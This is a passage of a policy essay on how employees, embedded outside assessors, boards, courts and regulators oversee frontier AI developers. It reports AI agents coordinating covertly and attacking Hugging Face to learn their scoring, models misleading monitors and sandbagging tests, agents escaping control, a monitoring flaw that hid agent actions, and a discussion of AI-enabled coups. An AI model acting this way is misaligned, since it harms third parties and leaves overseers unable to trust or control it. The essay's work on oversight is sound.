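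Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's full statement, which said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to go ahead with outside assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with several assessors the following month, including METR, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

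Both accounts could be largely accurate. A policy on sensitive information can be so broad that someone who works with outside evaluators breaks it by doing their job, and the company can then choose when to enforce it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because OpenAI has not said what the three shared. Similar disputes had arisen before. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

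The case also shows a gap in SB 53. METR is a nonprofit, so the law doesn't protect what staff tell it. Korbak's warnings to his managers might be protected if he reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor agents created a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. A company could prevent many such disputes by listing in advance what staff may share with each outside evaluator. In this dispute, the Foundation's safety committee could read the investigation's findings and say publicly whether they support the company's account.

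### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some gave misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

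OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said the public deserved to hear directly from these employees.

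Nobody can tell from two dozen anonymous sources what share of the staff agrees with them. But the technical claims fit OpenAI's admission that, when told to, Astra could fail a test on purpose without being caught.

The report also described a debate about keeping the most capable models for internal use only. As Anthropic told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Doing so would also prevent customers and independent researchers from examining the model. Staff would then be almost the only people outside management who knew how it behaved, so their freedom to speak would matter much more.

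### How far to trust employees

Employees with valuable shares may defend the value of those shares rather than the company's purpose, as many people suspect they did at OpenAI in 2023. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) describes many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Such large holdings are a strong reason not to take employees' silence as reassurance. They also make warnings more credible, because the people who speak out often have a lot to lose. The Axios report appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its staff could sell only a small part of their holdings.

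Employees are also a small, highly paid group whom no one elected, and their political views may differ sharply from the public's. This is a serious objection to letting them decide what a company does, as they come close to doing when they threaten to resign en masse. It is a much weaker objection to letting them give evidence, because a legislator or a board can check what they say and then disagree with them.

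Disclosure can also be dangerous. An employee trying to prove that a model can help build a weapon might publish the model's instructions for building it. This is a reason to protect reports to officials more strongly than reports to the press, as SB 53 does, provided that the officials have the expertise to understand the reports and the power to respond. If nothing happens after a confidential report, the employee must either stay silent or leak without legal protection.

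### When agents do the research

Staff have influence because the company needs their work, but it needs less of that work as its AI agents improve. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an Anthropic employee who had "barely written a line of code" since the company's Fable model arrived.

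Employees' influence may not decline at the same rate as AI agents take over their work. If a project needs ten kinds of task and agents can do nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still halt it. Staff could therefore keep much of their leverage until agents learn the last task. But fewer and fewer people would hold that leverage, and a chief executive can persuade or pay five engineers more easily than 700.

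*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and sometimes enough of those people refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, might no longer need anyone else's consent. The argument assumes AI systems that are both extremely capable and loyal to the group, and present systems are not reliably loyal to anyone. But a company that only wanted to launch a model over its staff's objections would need far less, because its agents would only have to replace the people who objected.

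Davidson and colleagues propose training models to refuse to help with a seizure of power, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and preventing any small group from having sole use of the most capable systems. The first measure would give the models some of the employees' power to refuse. It is hard to rely on because the company trains the models and can retrain them. Also, in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a team of agents carried on without the member that refused.

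Automation also reduces how much employees see of what their company does. People at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of the agents' work that automated monitors flag, so even an employee willing to speak out may have little to report. A developer could slow this loss by giving some safety staff the right to read any agent's records and to take what they find to the board or a regulator without a manager's permission. Staff are more likely to win such rights now, while the company still needs their work, than after that work has been automated.

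## Outside examiners with access to the company

Employees know more than anyone about how a developer behaves, but many own its shares and all depend on it for their jobs. Outside examiners can avoid both problems. Until recently they mostly tested models. OpenAI, for example, has let outside groups try early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how staff use it or whether anyone acted on a worrying result. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who are supposed to have access close to an employee's.

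### What an outside check needs

An examiner needs access to the evidence and the skill to recognise problems in it. The examiner's income shouldn't depend on the verdict, because examiners who lose clients by finding fault will tend to find less of it. The examiner must also be free to publish the result, or only the company will learn it. A bad verdict also needs a consequence, such as a delayed launch or a fine.

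If any one of these five conditions fails, the others can be useless. If each holds four times out of five, independently of the others, a problem is found and fixed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If access worked only one time in five, the figure would fall to 8%, even if the examiners were as skilled and honest as before.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let three people investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they got two days at first, and six in total after two further invitations. They took no payment, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging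 Face incident*, a blog post by the company noze.

In that time, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI had little influence over the text. In a redaction statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

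Time was a bigger constraint. At one message a minute, three people would each need about 49 eight-hour days to read 70,000 messages. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In addition, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Few people are better qualified for this work, so the difficulty was probably due more to the task than to the investigators.

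OpenAI also set the period in scope for the investigation, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives as 7–13 July. But OpenAI's staff had already noticed suspicious activity in late June. The investigators could therefore explain much about why the agents attacked, but much less about why people at OpenAI had let the evaluation go on, which matters more for judging the company.

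An overlapping exercise at OpenAI placed fewer limits on access but more on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to probe the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documents, and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. A company will often act on a private finding when the repair is easy and nobody disputes the problem, so publicity is more useful when the remedy would mean giving up a launch.

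METR wants investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack to become routine. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator needs expertise and independence, and shouldn't own equity in the company it evaluates. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team may not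 discuss what it learns, even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models are off limits to METR. The architecture could matter for safety, since some designs make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Anthropic fears leaks because METR also works for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a good enough reason.

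METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

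The first major test of these terms came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

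That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerates its research would help others copy its methods. But METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's reading. Because METR has the right to disclose the redactions, readers can at least know how much they are taking on trust.

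Six people is also a very small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic has almost 900 employees for each examiner. If all six did nothing but read transcripts of agents' work, at 50 each per working day, they would read 1.5% of those that the company's monitors flag, though that would still be 30 times as many as Anthropic's own staff review.

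Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, another evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* give much less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

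| Assessor | Scope | What the company can withhold or delay | Who pays, and other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | METR's policy is to take no fee for evaluations. Anthropic supplies offices and hardware |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run. A second study, of monitoring, is not yet agreed | Confidential information. OpenAI can ask for delays | METR's policy is to take no fee |
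| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice. Six people for four months | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it. OpenAI can ask for delays | A for-profit public benefit corporation that also offers a tool for monitoring AI agents |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Six weeks from early December | Confidential information, and all results about models used only internally. OpenAI can ask for delays | No fee. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment |
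| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information. OpenAI can ask for delays | A for-profit start-up that OpenAI reportedly considered buying |

Some delay in publishing a report is reasonable, because the report could describe a security hole that the company has not yet closed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed limit on delays would stop a company from using that time to keep a finding quiet until after a launch.

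The limits on talking to staff are more damaging. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in the same article that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

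Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some justification, since staff can be mistaken, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But an engineer who knows the company will hear about the conversation may not talk to Apollo at all, especially after the October dismissals. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed, has said that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access.

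Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap in the agreements, since the assessors may learn a lot about whether OpenAI's models are aligned but little about whether the company is.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. This restriction could also become more important if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, as some of their staff have discussed, because the public would then hear little about the most important models.

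Transluce's terms make its findings more likely to have consequences. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also take disputes about access to the committee, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. At Anthropic, the natural body to receive a bad verdict is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the board. Neither company has promised any specific action if an assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous.

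### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on auditors' independence in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

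The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The same audit firms behaved better under the new rules than under the old, which suggests that the old incentives were more to blame than the auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator. Because the plants got all the changes at once, the study can't show how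 much each one contributed.

Some of this applies directly to AI. A developer could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the examiner. Anthropic has partly done this, since its trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Repeating measurements would also help when evidence is redacted. Anthropic could let a second group see a random sample of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report and state whether they agree with METR's conclusions. Even the possibility of such a check would discourage carelessness by both Anthropic and METR.

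Other parts of the Gujarat scheme are harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a number, but two good researchers may disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, while only a handful of groups can examine a frontier developer. Choosing randomly among three or four of them would do little if they all depend on the same few companies for access. The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, and without that threat their honest reports might have changed much less.

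*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment on inspections that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time, on an overlapping set of plants. The regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and picked the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because inspectors using their own judgement were better at finding the worst offenders. It seems best to let chance or an independent body decide who examines a developer, and then to let the examiner decide what to examine, which is roughly the opposite of what OpenAI's agreements do.

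### A body that can overrule the company

Embedded assessors can report a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, can order fixes within a narrow area. Its members, mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, decide whether Facebook, Instagram or Threads should remove or restore particular posts. Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must reply to publicly but may refuse.

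Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the trust eventually needs more, so the board's independence is strongest just after a payment and weakens as the next one approaches. A permanent endowment would solve this. At a 4% return, a body that spent $40 million a year would need $1 billion, which is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's value.

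The board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has taken, and Meta has adopted many of its recommendations. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board, which later criticised the changes as hasty. Meta has kept its promise on individual posts, but it still controls the decisions that affect the most people.

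The board has also struggled to get information from Facebook. In 2021 it said the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Members learned of the programme's scale from press reports based on documents an employee had leaked. A body with binding powers can still be misled if the company controls what it sees.

For an AI developer, a comparable body might rule on one question at a time, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own safety framework. That would suit outsiders better than a general power over strategy, because the company would already have written the standard. The members would need far more technical help than the Oversight Board does. Although a post can be taken down after a mistake, a developer can't undo the harm a released model has already done, so the members would also have to decide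 before the launch.

### Licensing the examiners

Several proposals would stop developers from choosing their examiners or from judging the examiners' work. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to meet them. This works best for frequent harms. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a lax regulator could keep its licence for years, and companies would have an incentive to choose it.

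*Outsider Oversight* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, 2022) proposed a national body that would accredit AI auditors and help them get access. The United States has a precedent in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and in 2001 it collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In its 2023 inspections the board found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The sample leaned towards risky audits, but that is still a poor result after two decades of supervision. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Gujarat's experience suggests that this is a large part of the problem.

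Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will use one from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe its working conditions, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. These standards make agreements easier to compare, but developers can ignore them. Licensing evaluators would give the standards more force, but it could keep out new groups if the first licensed evaluators helped write the rules.

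Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers for access. Critics therefore suspect that they soften their findings to keep that access. METR's conduct gives some reason to doubt this. It told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and its account of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) also assessed whether the company's redactions were justified. Shutting out an evaluator with that reputation would hurt a developer, since people would ask what it was hiding.

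But it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator had softened its findings. An evaluator can leave an awkward question for next time, or choose the milder of two fair descriptions, without writing anything false. The pressure to do so is greatest when the next agreement hasn't been settled. Transluce will write up its six-week pilot while it settles the terms of a larger assessment planned for early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access Transluce gets. A developer could remove much of this pressure by granting access for several years at a time and letting someone other than its executives decide on renewal. Even then, evaluators would be in a weaker position than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

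## Regulators, courts and governments, and what keeps them to their purpose

Bank examiners can insist on staying in a bank because they have a government's authority. Governments could give the same authority to the people who check AI developers, and governments can also fine a company or halt its work. But a regulator is also an organisation, with a purpose set by law and staff who have their own interests, so it can fall short of its purpose for many of the same reasons as a company.

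### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and also regulates how developers manage risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which puts most of its duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

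The most important rule makes a company's own framework enforceable. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can sue. The company still writes the framework and can loosen it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less. The penalty is also small. If launching a month early would earn $100 million, a $1 million penalty would hardly affect the decision.

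The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends it as a first step because companies have most of the expertise and legislators need evidence before they write stricter rules. But the report notes that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented, which weakens the case for waiting.

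New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the large developers will pay for the office. The charge is compulsory, so they can't withhold money from a regulator they dislike.

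The European Union goes furthest in setting out how a company should manage risk internally. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. The developer must also decide who oversees each risk, who manages it and who independently checks that the arrangement works, and give those people enough resources. This division of responsibilities is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it.

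| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Largest penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | No known case under this law |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The new office receives reports, and New York's attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
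| EU AI Act and its code | Assess and reduce serious risks, and assign responsibility for them | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. That, unlike the American fines, is enough to change a launch decision.

### The first tests of SB 53

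The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was unclear. A company that writes and interprets its own rules can make compliance easier both when it drafts them and when it decides what they mean.

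The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a bigger gap, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the attack did not cause. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack qualified.

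In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he wanted the definition to include incidents like this one. OpenAI had already proposed amending the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget called this a surprising reversal, since OpenAI had earlier opposed the law.

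### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, relying on older and broader laws than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

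The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could be deceptive and destructive, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

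OpenAI answered that it had published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a weak defence. If every lab had identified the problem, it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable. American courts have also long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though few other tugs had them.

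The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2019 three paint makers agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that California cities and counties had brought over lead paint. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance verdict against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought nuisance law should not become a general way to regulate products.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the Foundation and the company would together owe $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. Such an order could require precautions after an accident that hurt nobody, without waiting for a disaster. But a judge with no expertise in AI might have to decide what safe testing looks like, and judges in different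 states could disagree. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversee it.

Bonta also has two roles here. He supervises California's charities and is supposed to protect the Foundation's assets, which a large judgment would reduce. His conditions for the 2025 restructuring gave the Foundation the power to halt dangerous work. If the case reaches trial, evidence about whether the Foundation knew of the earlier incidents would help show whether that power was useful.

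### How industry influences its overseers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion, three times what the companies would lose. But each company has reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $50. Regulatory capture occurs when such pressure leads a public body to serve the industry it oversees.

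For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how regulatory capture might happen in AI. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The sample was small, and the experts' concerns don't establish how often capture occurs. Most of these channels have since become easier to observe.

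Lobbying seems to have had some effect on both state laws. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before it passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%. New York's legislators had also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) writes that aggressive lobbying by technology companies led the governor to soften the bill. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because there are honest reasons to want the same rules in both states, and New York kept its shorter deadline and its new office.

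Campaign money became a much larger factor in 2026. Leading the Future, a political group whose main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favoured strict state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. After the November elections, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI did not seem to decide many races.

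The money may have had an effect despite these results. Leading the Future announced early on that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. That may have deterred other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, whatever happened to Bores, but nobody can know how many bills went unwritten as a result. Anthropic's donation deserves suspicion too, since a company that helps elect its future regulators can expect access to them.

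### Jobs, knowledge and orders from above

People who understand frontier AI are scarce, so the same people advise governments, companies and evaluators. The notes to *Trust but Verify* show that one of its 18 authors and advisers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. Another, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined Anthropic's trust, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, went to OpenAI. None of this is improper, and the report discloses it. A regulator can't do its job without people like these, but officials who hope to work for a developer one day may avoid making enemies there. Higher public salaries and a waiting period before officials can join a company they oversaw would both help, though a long waiting period might discourage good people from becoming officials.

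Overseers also depend on companies for facts. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even when a company opens its records, examining them can be expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, puts the cost of the AI processing in METR's Hugging Face investigation at $400,000, and OpenAI paid for it. An overseer whose analysis runs on the company's models, at the company's expense, has limited independence even if its staff take no fee. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can employ people able to test frontier models, but it still relies largely on developers' cooperation.

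Elected politicians can also order a regulator to change course. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. In late September 2026 he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "robust internal controls" that would leave the companies mostly to police themselves, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

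This is different from capture, because voters chose the president and can replace his party. Politics can also push towards stricter rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that some of the measures Newsom asked for in September had been in a bill he vetoed in 2024. Since the veto, the attacks had alarmed the public and he had become a likely candidate for president. A regulator that follows public opinion this closely may get better rules after an accident but will rarely have them before one.

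### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also punish a company for keeping to its purpose. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

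The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier whose product might refuse an order. Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model, and officials said that Claude had already declined some tasks. This argument reflected a belief that a private company should not make such decisions. After the appeals court ruled, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, welcomed the prospect that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

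Anthropic replied that Congress wrote these laws to stop hostile foreigners from sabotaging government systems, and that the laws did not cover an American company that openly stated its limits. It also argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and had not first given it a proper chance to respond.

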